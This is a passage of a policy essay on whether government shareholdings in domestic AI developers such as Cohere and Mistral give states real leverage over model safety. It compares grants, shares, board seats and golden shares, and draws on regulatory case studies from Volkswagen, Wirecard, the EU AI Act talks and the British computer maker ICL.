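The two sides also make opposite predictions about whether ministers would use such rights against a company they chose, and both argue from incentives. Testing either prediction would require comparing how governments treat companies they own with how they treat similar companies they don't. The two sides disagree, too, about whether any influence would outlast the final payment or a sale of the company.

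Dependence on foreign suppliers also complicates the case for champions. AI Now points out that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" and gains when countries build their own systems. A champion that runs on American chips may leave its government exposed to US government decisions. This matters for safety if a foreign supplier or its government could overrule a choice made by the company and its state shareholder.

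Leicht also disagrees with supporters of champions about whether these companies' models matter to the risk, because he thinks the frontier is what counts. Even if a stake gives a government some influence, it may be a poor use of money if a law, a testing institute or a purchasing contract would give it more. Sanders and Schneier want public institutions to build their own models and make private companies compete with them. But if Leicht is right that outside regulation of American developers is failing, the alternatives to ownership are weaker too, and a modest say over a domestic company may be the most that some governments can get.

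## What rights governments have obtained for their money

Canada and Britain both present their AI investments as ordinary business deals. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Mark Carney promised Ottawa would invest in Cohere on a "commercial basis". The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers founders "Market terms. Market speed." Ordinary investors negotiate rights that protect the value of their shares. A government that also wants a say over when a company releases a model has to negotiate additional rights, and public documents give little sign that Canada or Britain did.

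### Five instruments and one release

In the earlier example, a company wants to launch a model while the safety institute needs three more weeks to finish testing it. The government could have backed that company with a grant, ordinary shares, shares bought in stages, a board seat or a golden share, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. None of these would help here unless the contract covers testing.

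A grant pays part of the cost of a named project. The government can refuse to pay for anything else and may be able to recover money if the company breaks the agreement. The Government of Canada (2025) finalised a contribution of up to C$240 million to Cohere's C$725 million computing project in March 2025. The agreement runs until April 2049, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, so a grant's obligations can outlast its payments by many years. But the department's expected results concern data-centre capacity, and launching an AI model early would not obviously breach them.

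Ordinary shares make the government a part-owner. Venture investors often get a say over a sale of the company, new shares that would rank ahead of theirs and changes to its constitution, but managers decide when to launch a product. A small shareholder who objects to a launch can complain, try to sell its shares or try to replace the directors. In Canada, holders of 5 per cent of the voting shares can require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting. But removing a director takes a majority of the votes, and the meeting would probably come after the launch.

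If the government buys its shares in stages, it can withhold the next payment. This could work within three weeks if a payment is due soon and the contract requires testing to be finished first.

A director appointed by the government could ask the rest of the board to discuss a model launch, but would have only one vote. The director's duty to act in the company's interest could still allow a delay, since a harmful launch can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Boards seldom vote on individual models, but in 2024 OpenAI's board gave a committee the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. A government director on a committee like that would have real influence over a release.

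Patrick Pichette, the Canadian government's digital transformation chief, left Cohere's board to take the job. He told MPs in November that he had not been in contact with the company since and would stay out of government business involving it (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). Recusal is a sensible way to handle a conflict of interest, but it also prevents Ottawa from using what he knows about the company.

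A government with a golden share could stop the launch if releasing a model before the institute finishes its tests requires the government's consent. That clause would be hard to draft, because the company might offer the model to a few customers as a "preview", or use it internally, and argue that neither counts as a release. The company would also want a deadline for the government's answer, so that slow testing couldn't block a product indefinitely.

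### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada's stake in Cohere will be small. Cohere set out to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). Ottawa's C$1.6 billion would be about 23 per cent of the round. It would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company if the valuation includes the new money, or about 3.7 per cent if it doesn't (the company would then be worth C$42.7 billion after the round). These figures could change, because the government committed "up to" C$1.6 billion and Cohere (2026) has announced only the first close of its fundraising.

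Ottawa also has an older, indirect holding in Cohere. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and a private firm, Nexxus Capital Management, together committed US$100 million in September 2025, when Cohere was valued at about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Even if the bank had supplied all of the money, its share would have been only about 1.4 per cent, and later share issues will have reduced that. The bank's shares and the new stake would therefore total less than 6 per cent. Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to data from CB Insights cited in Trinh's *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (2026). The two holdings might be enough to call a shareholders' meeting, but Ottawa would need the support of many other shareholders to win a vote.

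The Prime Minister of Canada published five commitments that Cohere made as part of the deal.

| Commitment | Figure and deadline |
|---|---|
| Create technical jobs in Canada | At least 1,000 by 2030 |
| Spend on additional computing infrastructure in Canada | At least C$1.7 billion by 2030 |
| Keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters | None |
| Invest in research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates | None |
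| Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on safe development and use | None |

Of Cohere's commitments, only the promise to "keep working" with the institute concerns safety. An auditor could check the commitments on jobs and spending, but nobody can check this one without knowing what the work consists of. A company could comply by giving the institute every model three months before launch or, on a loose reading, by sending two engineers to a workshop each year. The wording also implies that Cohere was already working with the institute, so the promise is weak evidence of leverage.

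Cohere's pledge to follow Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI also came before the public money. The company signed the code in September 2023 (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024), more than a year before the grant. Ottawa therefore did not get the signature in return for the grant, although the young company may have signed partly in the hope of future support.

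Ottawa has kept the rest of the agreement confidential. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms. Opposition MPs asked how large the stake was, what influence came with it and what guarantees backed the promises. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, also asked what would happen if Cohere were sold or broke its commitments. Riehl reports that venture capitalists who spoke to BetaKit were still asking which milestones Cohere had to hit and what control mechanisms the government had obtained.

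The questions continued through November. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" and was open to repeating the deal (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*). Three weeks later, in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, Soltys (2026) asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, how much Canadians could expect to know about the government's growing portfolio. Soltys also raised a complaint from Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies.

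The confidential terms could include a strong safety clause, but I suspect they don't, because ministers usually announce the concessions they win. Carney's office published the jobs target and the headquarters promise, and a right to delay a dangerous model would have been easy to publicize too.

A secret clause could still work, since it only has to influence the company that signed it, but voters and MPs could not press a minister to use it.

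Any such clause would also have to let the institute's warnings affect the payments. Otherwise the testers would have to persuade officials whose job is to protect an investment.

### How staged payments lose their force

Canada will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its commitments. Carney's office has not published the schedule or said whether a broken commitment would stop the next payment. If it would, and Ottawa paid in four equal instalments of C$400 million, breaking a commitment before the last payment would stop the next C$400 million.

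A company loses the whole sum when a government withholds a grant, but when a government withholds a share purchase, the company keeps the shares and can offer them to someone else. It then loses only the difference between the government's price and the next buyer's. If the next buyer pays 10 per cent less than Ottawa, cancelling the full C$1.6 billion purchase costs Cohere C$160 million. A refusal to pay on safety grounds might frighten other investors into offering much less, so the table also shows the effect of a halved share price. In that case Ottawa also loses money on the shares it has already bought. Amounts in the table are in millions of Canadian dollars.

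| Instalments paid | Still owed | Cohere's loss if the next buyer pays 10% less | Cohere's loss if the price halves | Ottawa's paper loss if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 160 | 800 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 120 | 600 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 40 | 200 | 600 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |

Suppose waiting for the testers would cost Cohere C$100 million. If other buyers would pay 10 per cent less, even certain cancellation would no longer deter Cohere from going ahead without waiting once the second instalment was paid. If they would pay only half, the threat could work until the last payment. But by the third instalment, cancelling would lose Ottawa three times as much as Cohere, and Cohere's managers could work this out, so they would have reason to doubt the threat.

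The arithmetic leaves out the founders and employees, whose shares would also fall. That strengthens the threat to withhold money for as long as any payment remains, and a government could preserve the threat by keeping a large instalment until the end. A company that needs chips now will resist that, and one with other investors can refuse. Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, asked why Cohere needed public money, given the interest from Canadian pension plans and technology investors. If he is right that private money was available, Ottawa was in a poor position to insist on unusual terms.

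### Britain, France and South Korea

The British fund's investments are much smaller. At £10 million each, its £500 million would cover fifty companies, and £10 million put into a start-up worth £100 million buys a tenth of it. Founders also get faster visas and access to public data and contracts. One of the five sectors in which the fund wants to invest is "Trust, Safety & Assurance". Investing in companies that test and monitor AI could give Britain more and better testers, but it gives the state no leverage over the developers whose models they test.

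The fund's compute might give the government more leverage over safety than its shares. A start-up would use its GPU-hours on public supercomputers over weeks or months, so officials could suspend access part-way through. They could also make testing before release a term of use. Once the company had finished training its model, though, officials would have no access left to suspend.

France holds shares in Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which joined the company's first funding round in 2023 alongside private funds. The terms are not public, but a later deal gives some idea of what a much larger shareholder could get. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral and received an advisory seat on its strategic committee. A public bank with a smaller holding is unlikely to have obtained a veto over releases.

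South Korea ran a competition instead of buying shares. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build a Korean foundation model, gave them chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to drop teams at intervals until two remained. In January 2026 it eliminated two. It dropped Naver Cloud, part of the country's dominant search company, because it judged that Naver's model was not original enough. Naver had used a component from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

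A government can cut off a champion, even a famous one. Seoul could do so because it had other teams left, whereas Ottawa has backed only one company and would have no champion if it withdrew. However, the rule the Korean ministry enforced was about independence from foreign models, and a team that failed it was out. A safety rule would need to work the same way to have the same effect. The first round also gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' opinions. If safety only contributes some of those points, a team can make up for a bad safety result with good mathematics scores.

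### The American proposals

Plans for the US government to take shares in AI developers are still proposals. Bernie Sanders's plan would go furthest, because it would give government directors half the board seats, enough to block any release that came to a board vote. Managers could still launch models without a vote, however, unless a rule required releases to go to the board.

If it carried ordinary voting rights, the 5 per cent stake in OpenAI that Altman reportedly suggested would give the US government roughly the same position there as Canada has at Cohere, though the shares could be worth around forty times what Canada is paying. A shareholder's power depends on its percentage and its contract, so the higher value would not give the US more influence. If OpenAI wanted to give the government a say over safety, it could keep the shares and offer a right to delay a release. Its investors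 would lose less on paper than if it gave up the shares, but its managers would have less freedom.

### Control rights outside AI

The strongest rights any of these governments is known to hold required very little money. In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel for about $15 billion, on condition that the government received a golden share, for which it paid nothing. The president's consent is now required to move US Steel's headquarters from Pittsburgh, move production or jobs abroad, reduce promised investment, or, in certain circumstances, close plants.

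The US government used its golden share in US Steel within months. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly told the chief executive that the administration would use the share to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. This was real leverage, because the government changed a decision the company had already made. A veto over model releases could work the same way, although a minister can see that a steel plant is closing but would need testers to tell him that a model is dangerous.

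Intel received far more money but granted far fewer rights in return. In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker for a 9.9 per cent stake. Intel said the government would have no board seat or special access to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The main exception to this passive role is a warrant that lets the government buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel's share of its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent.

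The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel, some of which depended on construction milestones. The company said that, as part of the deal, Washington would give up its rights to reclaim earlier grants and to share in profits from them. The government therefore exchanged payments with conditions for shares with hardly any, so ownership is not always an improvement on a grant.

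China's "special management shares" are tiny by comparison. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 1 per cent of the main Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social media platform. Weibo told shareholders that the investor could appoint one of the unit's three directors and veto certain decisions on content and future financing. In 2021 another state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese company, whose services include the news app Toutiao, and also got one of three board seats.

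| Company | Public money | Holding | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | About 3.7–4.5% | Five public commitments; other terms confidential |
| Intel | $8.9 billion | 9.9% | No board seat; votes mostly with the board; warrant tied to the factories |
| US Steel | None | One golden share | Vetoes over headquarters, jobs abroad, investment and some closures |
| Weibo's Chinese operating company | 10.7 million yuan | 1% | One of three directors; veto over some content decisions |

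Among these companies, more public money did not bring more control. Nippon Steel could not complete its purchase without the president's approval, and Weibo cannot operate without the authorities' permission. Cohere wanted capital, which other investors also had. This suggests a government is most likely to obtain rights over safety when a company needs something only the state can give, such as approval for a merger, a security clearance or a licence.

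### Why the Chinese shares work

A 1 per cent holding would normally give an investor almost no say, but in China it gives the state influence because the state already has power over the company. Internet platforms need licences to carry news and video, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, can fine a platform or suspend its services. A company whose users and revenue are in China cannot threaten to move to another country. When the state's director objects to a post or a recommendation system, the objection therefore carries the regulator's authority, even if the rest of the board votes against it.

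Unlike regulation, the shares give the state a person inside the company who hears about decisions before they are carried out. The state also chose well in buying into the domestic operating companies that run the platforms, rather than the parent companies that foreign investors own. The regulator helped set up the fund behind the Weibo stake, so the shareholder and the enforcer are close to being the same body. Kalash warned against combining these roles, but here the combination is the source of the state's influence.

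Some of this would carry over to a democracy. A government could ask for a director in the subsidiary that trains and releases models, and could take a very small stake so that it would lose little if the share price fell. The director would need technical staff, because finding out whether a model helps with cyberattacks takes weeks of expert work, whereas a censor can judge a post by reading it.

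The rest either would not or should not carry over. Canada has no licence for AI developers that it could withdraw, and Cohere could move. Courts would limit what a minister could demand through a director. A general say over content would let a government press a company to change its chatbot's answers about politics, so a democracy would have to limit the right to testing and security.

Even China regulates AI releases directly rather than relying on its shareholdings. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

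## Whether governments go easier on companies they back

A government with the right to delay a release must also be willing to use it against a company it backs. On paper, state firms set up under ordinary company law typically get the same regulatory treatment as private ones, according to the OECD. Whether officials treat them alike in practice is easier to study in power, water and telephones than in AI, because public and private operators have worked side by side in those industries for decades.

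### Public and private polluters in the United States

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities that provide the same service under the same federal laws. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. Their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 per cent of the utilities.

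Directly comparing public and private facilities could mislead, since public hospitals may serve poorer areas and have less money for new equipment. The two political scientists therefore used regressions that control for facility type, local income and unemployment, past violations, state and year. The table shows how public facilities differed from similar private ones.

| Facilities | Violations | Penalties after a violation |
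|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely to break air-pollution rules; 20% more likely to be a "high-priority" violator | 20% less likely to receive a fine; 1% less likely to receive any sanction |
| Water utilities | 14% more health violations; 29% more failures to test or report | 3% less likely to face formal action |

The gaps in air-pollution violations are small in absolute terms. About 5 per cent of plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. Among the penalty results, only the gap in fines is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air-pollution sample to all industries, the gap in violations was no longer significant, which they attributed to comparing unlike facilities.

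They attribute the pattern to the obstacles public utilities face in complying and regulators face in punishing them. A private firm can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to customers, while the manager of a city utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges. The city also has political allies who can get a penalty overturned. A regulator that fines a public utility takes money from the people it is trying to protect, and it can't realistically threaten to close the only water supplier in town.

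Only part of this applies to a company like Cohere. Private shareholders would bear about 95 per cent of any fine, so a regulator need not worry much about punishing taxpayers. But if a country has only one champion, no domestic rival could replace it if it broke the rules, so its regulator has the same problem as one overseeing a town's only water supplier.

Later work on a third law, the Clean Water Act, complicates the result. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied 2,515 large facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016, and the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their findings. Municipal sewage works broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, and regulators acted against them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often and got less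 attention from regulators. Government facilities improved after a regulator acted against them, while private ones showed no measurable response. This suggests that regulators do not always go easier on public bodies, and that public bodies may respond better to enforcement than private ones do.

### Small stakes in Chinese app makers

Governments owned most of those American facilities outright, whereas Canada and Britain are buying small stakes. *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of different degrees of state ownership. It uses security scans from 2016 and 2017 that checked 6,211 popular Android apps from 4,558 Chinese developers for 120 kinds of flaw. In June 2016, China's legislature gave preliminary approval to a Cybersecurity Law that made companies answerable for such flaws. The paper compares how the number of flaws changed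 after that date in apps from private, partly state-owned and majority state-owned developers.

Majority state-owned developers had about 1.7 fewer flaws per app than private ones, where the average was 25.6. Developers in which the state held a minority had about 0.7 more than private ones, but that difference could be chance. The evidence that small stakes do harm comes from a curve fitted across all levels of ownership, on which flaws rise until the state holds about 40 to 45 per cent and then fall. The position of the peak is very uncertain.

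Lin and colleagues think leniency rises gradually with the state's stake in a company, as officials come to share the firm's interests and tip it off about inspections. They think control jumps once the state can appoint the managers, who then have careers to protect. A small state stake would therefore bring some leniency but little control. On their curve, a 4.5 per cent stake like Canada's in Cohere would be associated with about half an extra flaw per app, a small effect equal to 2 per cent of the average. The Canadian government also has none of the Chinese government's power over managers' careers.

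Ownership made no clear difference to the most serious flaws. Lin and colleagues attribute this to close monitoring by regulators, which forced firms of every kind to fix them. Ownership also made no difference in apps that depended heavily on advertising, where fixing flaws would have reduced revenue. The first result is encouraging for AI, since a firmly enforced rule against the worst dangers might bind champions and other companies alike. The second is less encouraging, because compliance is also expensive for a company under pressure to launch before a rival.

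The researchers measured how companies behaved and inferred from that that officials were lenient. The Volkswagen and Wirecard cases show more directly how officials acted.

### Volkswagen and Lower Saxony

The German state of Lower Saxony has far more power over Volkswagen than Canada does over Cohere. It owns 11.8 per cent of the shares but has 20 per cent of the votes, because many of the other shares carry no vote, according to Reuters' *VW promised continuity as Lower Saxony set for new leader*. Major decisions need more than four-fifths of the capital represented at a shareholders' meeting, so the state can usually block them. It may also appoint two of the 20 members of the supervisory board, which hires and dismisses the managers, according to Volkswagen's *Disclosures Required Under Takeover Law*. Stephan Weil, the state's premier, held one of those seats.

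None of this brought the company's emissions fraud to light. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and cut pollution only during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests showing much higher emissions. California's air regulator pressed the company for an explanation, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the accusation public in September 2015. There is no public evidence that the state's two directors knew about the software. A board seat gives access to what managers tell the board, and these managers were hiding it.

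The premier's conduct afterwards was mixed. He gave the company three months to account for the scandal in full, Rauwald reported for Bloomberg News. But before speaking about the fraud to the state parliament that October, he sent the text to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers. DW's *Weil says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017) reports that an employee accused the company of watering the speech down, and that Weil's office said it only wanted to avoid errors while American lawsuits were pending. Either explanation is awkward for a shareholder that is supposed to hold the company to account. In 2016, board members asked shareholders to clear them of blame before the investigation had finished. The state objected, then gave way under pressure from the chairman, according to Gardner Web's *Lower Saxony Falls in Line on VW Board Endorsement*. It did refuse to back the former chief executive,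 IndustryWeek reported.

But Lower Saxony did not regulate car emissions. Germany's car approval authority belongs to the federal government, which owned no Volkswagen shares. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that EU countries in general had broken their duty to enforce the ban on such software. Most had not run extra tests to find out why cars polluted so much more on the road than in the laboratory, and after the scandal they had imposed no financial or legal penalties on carmakers. Many of these governments had no stake in a carmaker, so ownership cannot explain most of the leniency, though a wish to protect jobs and exports might. American officials had less reason to hesitate, since Volkswagen was a foreign company competing with American ones.

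### Wirecard

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, went further for Wirecard, a payments company. Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018, and politicians valued it as a rare German success in financial technology. The state held no shares in it, but a subsidiary of the state development bank had lent it money.

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began reporting suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the share price dropped. In February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, imposed a two-month ban on new short positions in Wirecard, which are bets that its share price will fall. It had never done this for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists, on suspicion of market manipulation. Chancellor Angela Merkel raised the company's plans on a visit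 to China that September. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists, and BaFin's president lost his job.

BaFin's mistake may have had causes other than national pride. Short sellers had attacked Wirecard before, and Munich prosecutors had passed on a warning that another attack was coming. BaFin also regarded Wirecard as a technology company and directly supervised only its banking arm, so it had little responsibility for the accounts in question. But it acted quickly against the critics and was slow to act on their claims. A regulator with no attachment to the company would probably have examined both the case against the critics and their claims more carefully.

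Wirecard is evidence that officials can protect a company even when the government owns none of it. Selling the government's shares in an AI developer would therefore not necessarily make officials neutral.

The closest parallel in AI would be officials investigating a safety institute or outside researcher that had published evidence that a champion's model was dangerous. No such case involving Cohere or Mistral has come to light.

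### Three governments against rules for foundation models

The clearest AI case is the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding binding duties for foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 on which other companies build products. By the autumn negotiators were close to a tiered compromise, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper proposed that the law regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

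France and Germany each had a company to protect. The French state already held shares in Mistral, then six months old, through Bpifrance. Cédric O, President Macron's former minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he argued publicly that the Act could kill European AI. In Germany, Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha had just announced a financing package of about $500 million from German companies, and it too wanted lawmakers not to regulate the models. Ministers in both countries adopted the companies' main argument, that Europe would be regulating a technology before learning to make it.

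The extent of the companies' influence is harder to establish. Italy had no developer of comparable standing and signed anyway. The three governments may also have believed that regulation should target uses of AI, a respectable position that many lawyers and economists share. Still, they objected only after months of negotiation, and their objection matched what the two champions were asking for. Bpifrance's stake was too small to matter much financially to the French treasury, so if champion status influenced Paris, it did so more through ambition and personal contacts than through money.

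American developers would have gained too, because the paper would have exempted every foundation model sold in Europe from binding rules. For a safety advocate this was the most troubling part, since Europe would have given up those rules for OpenAI and Google, which were then near the frontier, to help Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were far behind.

The three governments did not get what they asked for, as the deal of December 2023 kept two levels of binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy on copyright and summarise its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, its developer must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission, rather than national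 authorities, enforces both sets of duties.

The champions did get some relief. Developers that publish their models' weights, as Mistral did with its first models, escape some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. At the time, outside estimates put hardly any model except GPT-4 above the threshold for systemic risk, so neither company faced the heavier duties. Developers can also show compliance by following a code of practice, which loosely resembles the voluntary codes in the joint paper. Macron criticised the deal within days, and France held out until shortly before EU ambassadors approved the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence.

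This episode matters more than most for judging the value of champions, because the EU's evaluation duty is the only binding one in Schwab and colleagues' survey, and two governments with champions tried to prevent it. If they had succeeded, France would have had a few shares in Mistral but no legal way to make it or any other company test a model.

In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than forty other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main duties. The same month Mistral said it would sign the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, including the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign the code. In November 2025 France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Those rules do not govern whether a developer tests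 if a model could help with cyberattacks, so the request bears less directly on safety practice than the 2023 paper did. Frazier counts both the EU and France among Mistral's backers, which is a reason to watch how the Commission enforces the rules on Mistral.

### Governments that punish their own

Defenders of state ownership can point to cases in which a government was hard on its own company. The best example is from June 2018, when prosecutors in Braunschweig, a city in Lower Saxony, fined Volkswagen €1 billion over the diesel fraud, and the company accepted the fine. Lower Saxony owned 11.8 per cent of the shares, so it bore about €118 million of the cost on paper, but the fine went into the state's budget and left it about €880 million ahead. A fine paid to the shareholder's own treasury weakens the argument that a stake makes punishment expensive. Delaying an AI model's release, by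 contrast, lowers the share price and brings the state no revenue.

The fine came almost three years after American regulators exposed the fraud, by which time punishing Volkswagen carried much less political risk. DW reported that the fraud had already cost the company as much as $25 billion by August 2017. Governments usually have to make safety decisions before a scandal, while the company is still popular and the evidence is uncertain. The Chinese results are better evidence that state ownership can make firms act early, since majority state-owned developers began fixing flaws before the law took effect. They also suggest that a government would need control of a firm, rather than a stake of a few per cent, to get that result.

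An independent regulator can reduce the conflict of interest. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) studied what new telephone companies in the EU had to pay the established operator to connect to its network. Regulators set this price, and a high one protects the established operator from competition. Prices were higher where the state owned part of that operator, but the difference was smaller where the regulator was more independent of the government.

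Formal separation is not enough, though. Most of the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data belonged to cities, while federal and state officials enforced the law, but the gap in fines still appeared. BaFin was a separate agency, but it answered to the finance ministry. A regulator's independence helps most when the minister who promotes the company can neither dismiss the regulator's head nor cut its budget, and when its staff can find the facts without relying on the company. American officials met both conditions in the Volkswagen case because they worked for another country. The Commission comes close for Mistral, because the French government cannot tell it to drop a case.

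Even a fully independent regulator can only enforce the rules it is given. In November 2023 the governments with national champions were deciding those rules, and no regulator had a say.

Canada and Britain have not separated the job of backing AI companies from the job of testing their models. Canada set up its AI Safety Institute inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that gave Cohere its computing grant. Britain put its AI Security Institute and its Sovereign AI Unit in the same ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If testers in either country wanted more time with a champion's model, their request could reach the minister who had promoted the company.

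## What earlier national champions gave their governments

Governments have held stakes in AI developers too briefly to show whether their influence lasts, but earlier national champions have longer histories. Britain and France backed computer makers in the 1960s, several European states built up Airbus together, and Taiwan paid for much of the chipmaker TSMC. These cases can be compared by whether the firm succeeded, whether state control lasted, whether the state had to keep paying, and whether ownership let the state shape the firm's conduct, above all on safety. The Dutch company ASML is a useful comparison because it grew with some public support but has no state shareholder.

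Five famous companies are a poor sample of the hundreds that governments have backed, because people mostly remember the worst failures and the biggest successes. But each company's history covers several decades.

### ICL

In 1968 the British government brought the country's main computer makers together in International Computers Limited (ICL). Tony Benn, the technology minister, argued that Britain should not depend entirely on foreign manufacturers, much as ministers now argue about AI. According to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, he offered £17 million over five years, roughly £250–300 million at today's prices. Research grants made up £13.5 million, and the other £3.5 million bought 10.5 per cent of the shares. The government paid a tenth of the share price at the start, so its stake and the right to a director on the board cost £350,000 up front.

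Benn attached conditions to the grants. ICL had to raise its research spending by a minimum amount to receive them in full, and it had to report regularly to officials. He told MPs in June that the government wanted some influence over the research because it was a major computer user, and that he would not use the shares to intervene in daily management (Hansard, 1968). He published the agreement, withholding only the company's forecasts, which he had paid accountants to check. Canada has not published its agreement with Cohere.

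The next government was no more willing to intervene. In 1970 an MP asked how the government would make sure that ICL met the needs of British researchers. The minister answered that ICL's product policy was a matter for the company's "commercial judgment" (Hansard, 1970).

ICL kept needing money. The government promised £14.2 million in 1972 and another £25.8 million in 1973. Christopher Chataway, the minister responsible, told MPs that ICL's forecasts showed no need for further help after 1976 (Hansard, 1973). He had negotiated better terms than Benn, including a share of future profits and a right to change the support if ICL paid higher dividends. But an opposition MP, Joel Barnett, pointed out that the combined £40 million nearly equalled the company's stock-market value of £41 million, and the state owned only about a tenth of the company.

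By 1979 the state held 25 per cent of ICL through the National Enterprise Board, a public holding company. It sold the shares that year for £37.2 million (answers in Hansard; Hansard, 1981), which valued the company at about £149 million. In 1981, when ICL was losing money, an MP cited press reports that an American rival might buy it for £80 million.

The sale was well timed as an investment, but it left the government with no shares in a company that it could not allow to fail. ICL equipment worth more than £300 million supported vital work in about twenty departments, including defence and tax collection. In March 1981 Keith Joseph, an industry secretary who disliked state intervention, announced that the government would guarantee up to £200 million of ICL's bank borrowing for two years. Hansard records that he assured MPs the government was taking no equity.

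The guarantee may have given ministers more influence than the shares ever had, because a company that cannot borrow without a state guarantee is in a weak position to refuse them. Three businessmen joined ICL's board soon after the guarantee, one of them as managing director, and an MP told the Commons he believed a minister "must have" told ICL that it needed changes at the top (Hansard 1981). This is only one MP's inference, though the timing is consistent with it.

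Joseph did not use that position to keep ICL British. In 1972 government policy required any partnership with a foreign firm to leave substantial research and manufacturing under British control, according to Hansard. In April 1981, when ICL was talking to two American computer makers, an MP asked Joseph to ensure that no foreign company took control of it. He replied that such talks were "a private matter between the parties concerned", according to Hansard (1981).

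STC, a British telecommunications company, bought ICL in 1984 but lacked the cash to invest in it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fujitsu Bids For British Firm*. In 1990 STC agreed to sell 80 per cent of ICL to Fujitsu of Japan for $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fujitsu Will Buy Control of U.K. Computer Firm* (1990). Thal Larsen's *Fujitsu gets hold of ICL* reports that Fujitsu later bought the last 9.9 per cent. Ministers allowed the sale of ICL, as they later did with Arm and DeepMind.

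The worst known harm from an ICL product came after the state had sold its shares. In 1996 an ICL subsidiary won the contract to build Horizon, an accounting system for the Post Office. Prosecutors used its figures against more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, over money that appeared to be missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could have caused the shortfalls. The government owned no part of ICL by then. It owned all of the Post Office, but this did not bring the faults to light, as ministers accepted the managers' assurances that the software was reliable.

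### Bull

France had a more pressing reason than Britain to want its own computers. In the mid-1960s the United States refused export licences for computers that the French atomic energy commission wanted for its hydrogen bomb programme, and General Electric took control of Bull, a leading French computer maker. In July 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. The champion it created, Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique, merged after ten years with Bull, which was by then controlled by another American company, Honeywell.

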